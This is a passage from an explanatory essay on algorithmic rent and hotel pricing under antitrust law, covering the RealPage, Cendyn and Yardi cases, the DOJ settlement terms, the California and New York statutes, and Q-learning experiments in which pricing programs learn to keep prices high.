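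Landlords could reject a recommended rent, but when the auto-accept setting was on, the software applied recommended rents without anyone approving them. The complaint alleges that RealPage pressed landlords to use this setting. A manager who wanted a different rent had to give a business reason. RealPage's pricing advisers followed up on rejections and could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) alleges that RealPage used several such strategies to get managers to accept its recommendations automatically.

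The advisers matter because they made it harder to depart from the recommended rent. Landlords did not have to punish a rival for cutting rents if RealPage could persuade the rival's manager not to cut them. The alleged method is much gentler than Interstate's threat to drop a distributor's films, and a landlord who insisted could still charge less.

RealPage also brought its customers together in user groups, committees and an annual event. The government alleges that competing landlords used these meetings to discuss pricing strategies and market trends, drawing on private data. It also alleges that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align their rents, and quotes their use of the phrase "a rising tide" to explain the effect. These meetings resemble the evidence in older hub-and-spoke cases more closely than the software does, because people can testify about what was said.

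### What happened to rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared American apartment buildings that adopted pricing software with others in the same market. They worked out by hand which property managers had adopted the software and when, then combined this with data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Adopters raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts, as a landlord with better information about demand would do even without help from its rivals.

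They also found that rents were higher in markets where more landlords had adopted the software, including in buildings that did not use it. To see whether this reflected coordination, they estimated how tenants choose among buildings and tested whether each adopter maximised only its own profit or also took account of other adopters' profits. The second explanation fitted the data better, and they estimated that coordination raised rents by about $25 a month for each apartment using the software.

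This is stronger evidence than a simple rise in rents after adoption, since better forecasting could also raise rents. But the test depends on its model of demand. If the model overstates how readily tenants move between buildings, it will understate the rents that independent landlords would charge, and part of the gap between those and actual rents will be wrongly attributed to coordination. Managers also did not adopt the software at random, and those who bought it may differ from those who didn't in ways the data do not capture.

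The White House Council of Economic Advisers built on this study in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (December 2024). It estimated that coordination through pricing software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month in 2023, and $3.8 billion in total, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. Its estimate for Atlanta was $181 a month. Rents were higher in 2023 than in the years Calder-Wang and Kim studied, but not nearly three times higher, so most of the gap between their $25 and the council's $70 must come from other differences in the data and assumptions. The council's figure is best read as a rough estimate of the size of the cost.

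RealPage replies that landlords accept its recommendations less than half the time, that fewer than 10 percent of US rental units use its software, and that buildings using it have fewer vacancies than average. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman also argues, in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, that the company's past use of pooled data led to lower rents.

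The acceptance rate depends on what counts as acceptance. Former RealPage employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90 percent of RealPage's recommendations. A manager who receives a recommendation of $2,000 and charges $1,990 has rejected it on a strict count, even though it influenced the rent. Partial acceptance can also bring most of the extra profit, as in the two-seller market, where half of the price rise brought three quarters of it.

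The national market share is a weak defence because a renter in Charlotte cannot choose an apartment in Cleveland. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. That is well below the 90 percent of chicken sales that Agri Stats covered. Tenants in those cities could rent apartments priced without RealPage, which should have limited how far the software could raise rents.

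The point about vacancies is better, at least in principle. Sellers who coordinate usually sell less, so full buildings would be surprising if the software were leading landlords to keep apartments empty. However, RealPage's customers run large, professionally managed complexes, which may fill up more easily than the average American rental. The useful comparison is with similar buildings nearby that do not use the software.

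### The 2023 ruling in Tennessee

The renters' lawsuits went to a single federal court in Nashville, where RealPage and the landlords asked Judge Waverly Crenshaw to dismiss them. In December 2023 he refused, but he ruled that the renters' main claim did not qualify for the per se rule, under which courts condemn price-fixing without examining its effects.

Crenshaw thought the renters had plausibly alleged an agreement among the landlords. He found it most persuasive that each landlord had given RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage required the same from its competitors and would use it all to recommend rents. His reasoning is close to that of *Interstate Circuit*, where each film distributor knew the others had received the same letter. On this view, the landlords could form a rim by handing over data on the same terms, even if they never spoke to one another.

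The landlords kept some control of their rents. They could reject RealPage's recommendations, and they did so to different degrees. The arrangement also combined vertical contracts between RealPage and its customers with the alleged agreement among competitors, and courts had little experience with such arrangements. Crenshaw therefore applied the rule of reason, which meant the renters would have to prove harm to competition in particular markets.

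Because this was an early ruling, Crenshaw had to assume that the renters' allegations were true, and he made no finding about what RealPage had done. But the ruling made the case harder to win. RealPage's argument that it priced only a small share of American apartments would hardly have mattered under the per se rule, but under the rule of reason both sides would need economists to debate that share city by city.

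The Justice Department had urged Judge Crenshaw to apply the per se rule. When it brought its own case eight months later, it prepared to meet the harder rule-of-reason test. In its filing on the landlord Pinnacle, for example, it alleges that RealPage and its customers together had enough power in each local market to harm renters.

### The federal settlement

On 24 November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement. Its central distinction is between training a model and running it.

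Training finds general patterns in past data. A model might learn from thousands of old leases that a 5 percent rent increase leads one tenant in ten to move out. At runtime, the software uses that model to recommend a rent for a particular apartment today. The same information can affect recommendations very differently depending on whether it is used in training or at runtime. If a competitor across the street gave a tenant a private discount yesterday, the software could use that lease at runtime to change its recommendation this morning. In a large set of old training data, the same lease would only slightly affect the general pattern.

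With two exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it generates a recommendation. It may use the landlord's own data and public information. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area, but it may not use the same data for different owners in one area. It may also make limited use of market surveys it conducted before 30 September 2024.

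Under the settlement, RealPage may train models on private leases only if the data is at least 12 months old and the lease is no longer in force. The settlement treats leases as expired after 16 months, because only about 7 percent of American leases run for more than a year. RealPage may not train any model on rents except AI Supply II, which needs past renewal offers to predict whether a tenant will accept a new one.

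The three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. Future models trained on private data may not distinguish between places within the country. If the data shows only that a lease comes from Texas, it gives a model little information about any one neighbourhood in Dallas.

**Software features.** Each landlord must choose its own auto-accept settings, and RealPage may not obstruct landlords who override a recommendation or reward those who accept. If the software lets rents go 10 percent above the ceiling, it must also let them go 10 percent below the floor. The landlord chooses the percentage. In the earlier example, a 10 percent margin would allow rents from $1,620 to $2,420, so all three of the models' recommendations would stand. RealPage may not artificially lower a building's target number of leases or use competitors' data in the guardrail that raises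 rents once the target is met.

**Advisers, surveys and meetings.** Pricing advisers may not disclose one owner's private data while helping another set rents. RealPage must stop calling or emailing landlords to collect private market information. At its meetings, it may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on private data, or help landlords discuss either.

The settlement lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. The department chooses a monitor, paid by RealPage, for three years and can extend the appointment by up to 18 months. It may also inspect the software's code. If the settlement runs the full seven years, RealPage will probably operate for more than two years without a monitor, although the department will still be able to inspect the code.

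The settlement involved no fine and no admission. The court almost certainly gave it final approval in May 2026. MLex reported this in the headline *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), although the text beneath it, dated 18 May, refers to "preliminary approval". WSOC-TV described a final judgment of nearly 40 pages, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported that the judge had approved the deal. Preliminary approval is a step in class actions, whereas in a government antitrust case the public comments on a proposed judgment, the department responds, and the judge decides whether to enter it. The department had published its response on 8 May.

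A later court filing makes it slightly less clear whether the court had entered the RealPage judgment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge, from July, defines the RealPage judgment as one the court had "entered", but elsewhere refers to what Willow Bridge may do "after entry" of it. The second phrase may be left over from earlier landlord settlements. However, MLex was wrong to report that the states had settled.

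### Renters, landlords and states

Nearly 40 landlords agreed to pay renters a total of $359,925,000, the sum given on the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. The landlords denied wrongdoing but agreed to change some of their practices. The court in Nashville approved the settlements in October 2026, according to Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

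If the White House estimate of $3.8 billion a year is roughly right, the landlords' settlement equals about five weeks of that cost, for a period that lasted seven years. The comparison is a little unfair to the settlement because renters would have had to win under the rule of reason to get anything, and landlords dispute that they owed them any money.

The Justice Department also settled separately with at least five of the six landlords it had sued. Cortland settled in January 2025, Greystar in August, and LivCor in December. Willow Bridge agreed to similar terms in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September. Greystar is by far the largest and manages over 820,000 rental units. Courthouse News reports that Judge William Osteen approved Greystar's federal settlement in March 2026. Greystar and LivCor also each agreed to pay $7 million to nine states.

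According to the Department of Justice, the Willow Bridge settlement bars the company from using another company's pricing software if the vendor trained it on other landlords' private data, however old. This is stricter than the rule for RealPage itself, but it has little practical effect because another clause lets Willow Bridge use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage settlement. Other vendors must also certify that their products comply. RealPage is exempt once the court enters the judgment in RealPage's case, because it has its own monitor. Landlords may therefore find RealPage the easiest vendor to use, even though the government had accused it of monopolising the market for rent-pricing software.

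The nine states that sued alongside the department are still pursuing RealPage. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reported in September 2026 that the company argued its federal settlement had left them with nothing to sue over. About two weeks later, the North Carolina court refused to throw out their case, but it did not decide whether RealPage broke the law. *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026) gives Oregon's view of the ruling.

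The District of Columbia and other states, including Arizona, Kentucky, Maryland, Nevada, New Jersey and Washington, have brought their own suits. Under a July 2026 ruling described in Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, five of these governments can still seek fines and court orders but cannot recover damages for residents whose claims the class settlements had already resolved. The District has continued to collect from landlords, and in September it reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two of them, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

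### Can a common algorithm still fix rents?

Critics of the federal settlement think RealPage could keep coordinating rents without any private data at runtime. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, asked the Justice Department to explain how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. In its summary, *AAI Files Comments with DOJ on Proposed RealPage Settlement*, the institute raised the possibility that the company could continue as an "algorithmic cartel manager". A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the deal a green light for algorithmic price-fixing across the economy. The department answered eight public comments in May 2026 and left the settlement unchanged.

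Whether the critics are right depends on the common algorithm's objective and what it has learned. A program that uses only public prices, estimates demand correctly, and treats the rival's price as fixed is harmless even when both sellers in the two-seller market use it. Starting from a price of 1, it will recommend 0.75, then about 0.69, then 0.67, and settle at the competitive price of 2/3.

Now suppose that the program estimated demand from a period in which the two sellers always changed their prices together. A seller that raises its price by 0.1 on its own loses 0.1 of a unit in sales. In these records it lost only 0.05, because its rival's price rose too and customers could not save money by switching. A program that does not account for the rival's price will estimate that sales equal 1 − 0.5 × price. The most profitable price is then 1, which the sellers would also choose if they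 colluded, even though nobody has used current private data or intended to fix a price. If both follow the recommendation, each sells half a unit, as the program predicted, so the results will never reveal the mistake.

The settlement blocks much of this route by keeping rents out of the training data for AI Demand and AI Supply I. But AI Supply II can still learn from old renewal offers, and in the settlement's first years those offers will come largely from the period when, according to the government, RealPage was aligning rents. If tenants accepted large increases then because nearby buildings were also raising rents, the model may predict that tenants will generally accept them. The effect should be weaker than in the example, since real rents never move exactly together, but the monitor ought to check for it.

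Landlords can also learn a good deal about rivals from public data. Under the Willow Bridge settlement, public data includes asking rents, advertised discounts, and anything a landlord would tell a person who reasonably presents as a prospective renter. A system that reads listings every morning will detect an advertised rent cut within a day. The settlement therefore lengthens the detection lag mainly for private discounts, such as a free month offered to a tenant who threatens to leave. These discounts are valuable to tenants, and before the settlement the shared lease records could expose them quickly.

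Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended the settlement in a post, calling it "as good as any relief we would get" (quoted in Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case*, 2025). The department's account of what it would have sought at trial partly supports her. It would have asked the court to stop RealPage from sharing private data, using features that align rents, and hosting discussions of pricing strategy, and the settlement deals with all three. The department would also have had to win first, probably under the rule of reason, while landlords kept using the software.

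A trial victory would have given other plaintiffs a judgment they could generally rely on, whereas the department acknowledges that its settlement does not count as evidence of a violation in private lawsuits. A trial might also have produced a ruling on one of the government's main claims, that landlords who knowingly adopt a common pricing program have agreed to align their rents. The court's approval of the settlement does not decide that claim, because a judge reviewing such a settlement asks only whether it falls within the reaches of the public interest.

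Slater's claim therefore holds up fairly well for sharing private data and less well for using a common algorithm. The critics disagree partly with the case the department chose to bring, since even its proposed trial remedies would have let competing landlords keep using the same software. The landlord settlements come closest to addressing this. Willow Bridge's settlement bars it from agreeing with a competitor, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product, but the two may still choose the same one independently.

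## Las Vegas hotels, Yardi and state laws: when using the same software is an agreement

Competing landlords may choose the same pricing software, as long as they do not agree to do so. Guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels tested whether such independent choices can themselves violate the Sherman Act, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in August 2025. Less than a year later, another appeals court revived a case about the same software in Atlantic City. Renters have raised similar questions in lawsuits against Yardi, a property-software company, winning in one court and losing in another. California and New York have changed the rules by statute.

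### The Las Vegas case

The hotels licensed three products from Cendyn, a hotel technology company. GuestRev recommended room prices at least once a day, using prices and bookings that the hotel supplied continuously. A hotel could leave it on "autopilot", which sent the recommended prices straight to the hotel's own system. A manager needed special permission in the software to override a recommended price. GroupRev quoted rates for group travel, and RevCaster collected competitors' public prices. Cendyn claimed in its marketing that clients accepted GuestRev's recommendations 90 percent of the time.

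The guests first made an ordinary hub-and-spoke claim, that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software and follow its prices. They also argued that each hotel's licence from Cendyn was an agreement and that the licences together had raised prices. This second claim did not depend on any agreement among the hotels.

Judge Miranda Du dismissed both claims in *Gibson et al v. MGM Resorts International et al* in 2024, partly because the hotels were free to reject the recommendations and, she found, often did. That finding seems at odds with Cendyn's 90 percent acceptance rate, but Cendyn gave that figure for its clients in general, and the guests had no rate for these hotels.

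The U.S. Department of Justice supported the guests on appeal in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2024). But the guests abandoned their hub-and-spoke claim during the appeal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), Judge Bea, writing for the Ninth Circuit, therefore assumed that each hotel had bought the software independently and asked only whether the licences restrained competition in hotel-room rentals.

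He held that they did not. A licence obliges a hotel to pay and Cendyn to provide software. It does not oblige the hotel to charge any particular price or stop it from using another vendor. Bea did not regard the licences as vertical agreements, because Cendyn supplies nothing that a hotel needs to offer a room. He compared the company to a tax adviser, who may raise a hotel's profits without taking part in the market for rooms. He argued that if every contract followed by higher prices called for a full inquiry under the rule of reason, a hotel might have to defend its room rates because it had hired a painter for the dining room.

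The guests cited a 1960 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association for circulating a price list that no dealer had to follow. Bea answered that those dealers had agreed with each other to use the list as a starting point, and that the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had made a similar agreement.

He also thought the software left the hotels with as much reason to compete as before. If a research firm tells every hotel on the Strip that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late checkout, but each still wants the others' customers. The comparison is a little generous to the hotels, because research on guests' habits leaves each hotel to work out its own price, whereas GuestRev supplies one. In the two-seller market, each seller could still gain by undercutting a recommended price of 1, so Bea is right that the incentive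 to compete would remain, but a seller that accepts recommendations automatically may never look for the better price.

Bea left three questions open. The analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others. Hotels that agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations could be liable even if the software let them refuse. He also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a vendor binding control over its prices.

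In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025), the American Antitrust Institute urged a larger panel of judges to rehear the case, but the ruling stood. The guests then asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether agreements between competing firms and a common pricing vendor are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026. The ruling therefore remains binding in the western states, but the Court has not endorsed it.

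### The same software in Atlantic City

Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels sued over the same Cendyn products. A federal judge in New Jersey found their complaint much like the Las Vegas one and dismissed it in September 2024. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

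These guests had kept their hub-and-spoke claim, and they alleged that Cendyn's software combined the hotels' private data. They said it used each hotel's current prices and occupancy, and those of its competitors, to recommend a rate to that hotel. They also alleged that Cendyn told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, each would benefit from the others' data and charge much more than it could alone. Hotels were supposed to override a recommendation only in "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored them on how often they did so. A Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

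Judge McKee, who wrote the opinion, gave considerable weight to the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel loses gambling profit as well as room revenue when a room is empty, so it has more reason than other hotels to cut its rates when bookings fall. In the two-seller market, if each guest also brings in 0.2 of gambling profit, the competitive room price falls from 0.67 to 0.53, while the price that maximises joint profit falls only from 1 to 0.9.

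The guests alleged that the Atlantic City hotels did the opposite. Between 2017 and 2019, their combined occupancy fell 8 percent while their room revenue rose 22 percent. In 2022 they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. McKee could think of no explanation other than collusion.

The figures are less conclusive than that. American consumer prices rose by about 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for more than half of the later increase. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, and its occupancy mostly rose while its prices showed no clear trend. Official reports that McKee cites show that gambling fell from about 72 percent of the industry's revenue in the 2017 report to 55 percent in the 2019 report, while rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. Filling the casino may have become less important, although higher room prices would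 themselves have shifted the shares this way. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case does not have to choose between these explanations, and McKee made no finding about how the software works or whether the hotels colluded.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that put the same pricing formula into Excel would also be breaking the law. McKee replied that a spreadsheet does not collect rivals' private information and use it to recommend prices to them. He borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under her test, if it would be wrong for a man called Bob to gather every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm to do so too.

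Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts that could return the issue to the U.S. Supreme Court. The conflict is smaller than the results suggest, because Bea had expressly set aside both the sharing of confidential data and an agreement among the hotels. Oddly, the two groups of guests described the same vendor's products very differently. Unless Cendyn's software works differently in the two cities, they cannot both be right about whether it combines clients' data. The New Jersey court can now examine that question.

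### Yardi: the allegation and the code

A California court has examined that question for Yardi, whose product Revenue IQ (formerly RENTmaximizer) recommends rents. Renters filed *Mach v. Yardi* in February 2024, alleging that Yardi's clients used the software to exchange private information and raise rents. Early in the case, Yardi produced evidence about how the program calculates its recommendations. On 6 October 2025, Judge Michael Markman granted the defendants summary judgment, so they won without a trial.

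In its statement on the ruling, Yardi (2025) said the court concluded that Revenue IQ "does not, and by design cannot" use one client's confidential prices to make recommendations for another. Yardi has an obvious interest in that description, but Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) also attributes the outcome to the evidence Yardi produced.

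Renters had done better in Seattle, where they sued Yardi and ten companies that owned or ran apartment buildings in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc*, a case in the Western District of Washington. Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the case in December 2024. He ruled that collusion through an algorithm can be classic price-fixing, which courts condemn under the per se rule, according to A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024). Lasnik treated the software as a new way to commit a familiar offence, whereas Judge Crenshaw had chosen the rule of reason for RealPage a year earlier, partly because courts had so little experience with pricing software.

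The Washington and California rulings do not contradict each other, because Lasnik had to assume the renters' allegations were true, while Markman had evidence to test them against. But the California result has not ended the Washington case. In March 2026 the court removed ten out-of-state defendants because it lacked jurisdiction over them, as Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026) reported. By mid-October the court had largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*.

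The landlords' records matter because source code can show whether a program uses one client's data to price another's apartments, but not whether the landlords had promised each other to follow the program. Bea himself accepted that competitors who agree to follow non-binding recommendations are fixing prices, and nothing in his reasoning makes this depend on the data behind the recommendations.

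### Which facts decided the cases

The most important fact in these cases has been whether the vendor pooled competitors' data. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a claim can survive dismissal if the plaintiffs allege that competitors gave a vendor sensitive private information and the vendor pooled it to recommend prices. Without that allegation, courts tend to dismiss the claim that the competitors had an agreement.

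Pooling is some evidence of an agreement because a firm would not normally let a vendor use its current prices to advise its rivals, but might if it expected their prices in return. This is close to the inference Crenshaw drew about RealPage's landlords. Pooling is a rather crude guide to harm, though, because it covers both training a model on old bookings and using this morning's private discounts to recommend prices.

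Whether a vendor's software pools data is also hard for an outsider to discover before suing. The New Jersey trial judge wanted the guests to explain how the algorithm exchanged information, and the Third Circuit objected that only Cendyn's own records could show this. The judge's requirement would have given the most protection to vendors who disclosed the least about their software. But if a bare allegation of pooling is enough, vendors whose software pools nothing will face expensive lawsuits, as Yardi did. In *Mach*, the court looked at the software first, which reduces that cost without relying on either side's description.

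The two appeals courts differ more on how much knowledge of rivals' conduct can count. In Bea's view, a hotel that buys Cendyn's software knowing that its competitors use it has merely made the same business decision. McKee considered the allegation that the Atlantic City hotels knew more: that they were all contributing private data, that the recommendations drew on it, and that their competitors knew this too. That resembles the shared knowledge in *Interstate Circuit* and *Eturas*, and is a good deal more than a hotel could learn from a client list on a vendor's website.

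The hotels relied heavily on when they adopted the software. In Las Vegas, Caesars started in 2004, Wynn in 2008 and Treasure Island around 2010, and the other two hotel operators were using it by 2014. Adoption in Atlantic City was spread over about 14 years. With dates so far apart, it is hard to believe that the hotels agreed to adopt the software together, since Caesars could hardly have counted on rivals signing up a decade later.

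They are weaker evidence against a later agreement about how to use it. McKee looked at what the hotels did from mid-2018, when all of them had the software, and noted that a vendor can add features long after its clients have signed. In Las Vegas, all the hotels were already using GuestRev in 2015, when its developer bought RevCaster and made it easy to include competitors' public prices in the recommendations. One update can change what every client's software does, as the discount cap did in *Eturas*.

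The hotels' freedom to reject recommendations helped them in Las Vegas but not in Atlantic City. Bea observed that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or finds them convenient. McKee answered that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if some later charge something else, and he thought a 90 percent acceptance rate supported the claim of an agreement. The rate by itself fits both views, because people can also follow good advice that often. It would be more useful to know what happened in the other 10 percent. If a hotel tried to cut its rates in a weak month and Cendyn talked it out of the cut, that would be much better evidence of coordination than a high average acceptance rate.

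### What California and New York changed

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 325 on 6 October 2025, the same day Yardi won in *Mach*. The bill amends the Cartwright Act, the state antitrust law under which the *Mach* renters had sued, and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law concerns common pricing algorithms, which it defines as methods, including software, that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or other commercial term. The data need not be private, so GuestRev would probably have met the definition once RevCaster was supplying competitors' public rates, even if Cendyn never combined its clients' confidential records.

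Using such an algorithm is still legal in itself. AB 325 prohibits two things:

- using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade;
- using or distributing one while coercing another person to adopt the price or term it recommends.

The first prohibition adds fairly little, because such a conspiracy was already illegal. The second is newer, since a plaintiff who can prove coercion does not need to prove that competitors agreed. But the law does not define coercion. A vendor that cancels the contract of any client who overrides a price would clearly risk violating it. It is less clear whether giving a client a low score for frequent overrides, or calling a manager's superior, would count as coercion.

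AB 325 also sets a lighter standard for complaints in every conspiracy case under the Cartwright Act, whether or not it involves an algorithm. Plaintiffs must state facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but they need not state facts that tend to rule out independent action. Guests in the position of those in Las Vegas could therefore point to parallel price rises and shared software without first ruling out every innocent explanation. They would still have to prove their case later, so the new standard would not have changed the result for the renters in *Mach*, who lost on the evidence.

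New York's law goes further but covers only residential rents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 15 December. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function". To meet that definition, the software must collect rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords or managers, process them by computation, which includes training an algorithm on them, and recommend rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms.

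A landlord breaks New York's law if it knowingly, or with reckless disregard, sets rents on the recommendations of such software. A vendor can be liable for operating or licensing it. The law treats use of the software as the agreement, so a tenant does not need letters, meetings or a suspicious pattern of adoption to prove that landlords agreed with one another. The requirement of knowledge or recklessness gives some protection to a landlord misled by its vendor, but probably not to one that never asked where the recommendations came from.

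The law covers historical as well as current data, so it appears to include the training on old leases that RealPage's federal settlement allows. A product that complies with the settlement could therefore still be illegal for a landlord in Brooklyn to use.

RealPage sued in federal court in Manhattan in November 2025 to block the law. It argued that a rent recommendation is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that New York had banned even advice drawn from public information. States can punish price fixing even when it is done through speech, but RealPage's argument has some force because New York does not require proof that anyone fixed a price. It is strongest for software that reads public listings and weakest for software that uses one landlord's private discounts in another's recommendations.

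### Arguments about the new laws

Supporters of such laws can point to forms of coordination that involve no private data. Suppose the two sellers in the earlier market both charge 1, and each independently buys a program that reads public prices and immediately matches any cut. If one seller lowers its price to 0.75, its rival's program will match it. The first seller will then sell 0.625 units and earn about 0.47, less than the 0.5 it earned before, so neither seller has any reason to cut. Customers pay the collusive price although nobody has pooled data or made an agreement. These sellers would be protected under Bea's reasoning and probably under McKee's too, because McKee's ruling depended on the exchange of private information.

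California's AB 325 would not clearly cover them either, because although the program is a common pricing algorithm, there is no conspiracy or coercion. The law makes it easier to begin a lawsuit about shared software, but it leaves the court to decide most of the question of whether the rivals agreed. New York's law might cover a similar program for rents if a court decides that software collects data "from" landlords when it reads public listings.

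The objection to New York's approach is that its definition also covers harmless software, such as a program that takes the rival's price as fixed. Like the program that matches every cut, it processes competitors' prices and recommends a price. If landlords abandon pricing software, tenants could also lose the deeper rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found among its users in weak markets.

Bea raised a related worry, that firms might have to avoid a good supplier because a competitor had hired it first. This is a stronger argument against New York's law than against California's, which lets firms share a vendor if they neither conspire nor coerce anyone. In New York, cautious landlords can still use software trained only on data from their own buildings. A company with 50,000 apartments would lose little, but the owner of a single block has too few leases to train a program well. The law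 may therefore be hardest on small landlords, who are least able to influence rents.

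## Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

A program that matches every price cut keeps prices high because somebody wrote that rule into it. Researchers have been testing whether programs can learn such rules on their own. If they can, sellers who never communicate, pool no data and use different vendors could still charge prices above the competitive level, probably without breaking any US law. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a study of learning agents, contrasts this outcome with the Topkins case, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

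### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a method from 1989 by which a program finds out through trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, and a column for every action. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later profits counting for less. After each action, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

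new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next state)

Here δ is still the weight on the next period's profit, and the learning rate α (alpha) is the weight on the latest experience. Suppose a cell holds 5, the action earns 0.3, and the best cell in the next state holds 5.2. If δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15, the latest experience is worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, and the cell rises to 5.036. Because the rule includes the value of the next state, a price cut that earns a lot today can still get a low Q-value if it leads to a state in which the rival charges a low price.

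The program also has to try actions that look bad, because its early estimates are mostly wrong. In the usual design, it picks a random action with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

### Two programs and a forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two of these programs competed to sell similar products. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a price of about 1.92 would have maximised the sellers' joint profit. Each program could choose among 15 prices in and just beyond that range, and it stored both sellers' prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and 3,375 cells. The programs started with no information about demand, could not communicate, and were not instructed to collude.

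The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. They treated a session as settled once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. The profit-gain index, which is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at maximum joint profits, averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 depending on the settings, and was 0.85 in the setting they studied most closely.

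The researchers also looked for punishment of price cuts, because high prices alone would not show that the programs had learned to collude. They took pairs of programs whose pricing had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and let the other respond. A rival that had been charging 1.78 typically dropped to about 1.54 in the next period. Both programs then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended within five to seven periods. When the forced cut was the one that earned the most in the short run, it left the program that made it worse off in more than 95 percent of cases. Across cuts of different sizes, that program typically lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

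In the detection-lag formula, the loyal seller abandons the high price for good. These programs never did, probably because they experimented with prices at random. Sooner or later, a chance price cut would have started a permanent price war. The best evidence that they were punishing each other is that after small forced cuts, both programs lowered their prices below the original cut before recovering. A simple drift back to their usual prices would not explain the further drop.

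Programs without memory cannot punish, and their index was only slightly above what rounding to the 15 available prices could produce. The index also fell to 0.16 when the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, and rounding could account for up to 0.12 of that. More competitors made collusion harder but did not end it. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

### Objections to the Q-learning results

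The programs learned very slowly. At a middling setting, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, and at that pace 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their programs in a simulation first.

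They gave each trained program a new partner to test how well its training carried over. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned applied only to one rival. The index then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still mean years if prices change hourly. Faster methods would better answer the objection that learning takes too long. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much sooner, though only in some runs.

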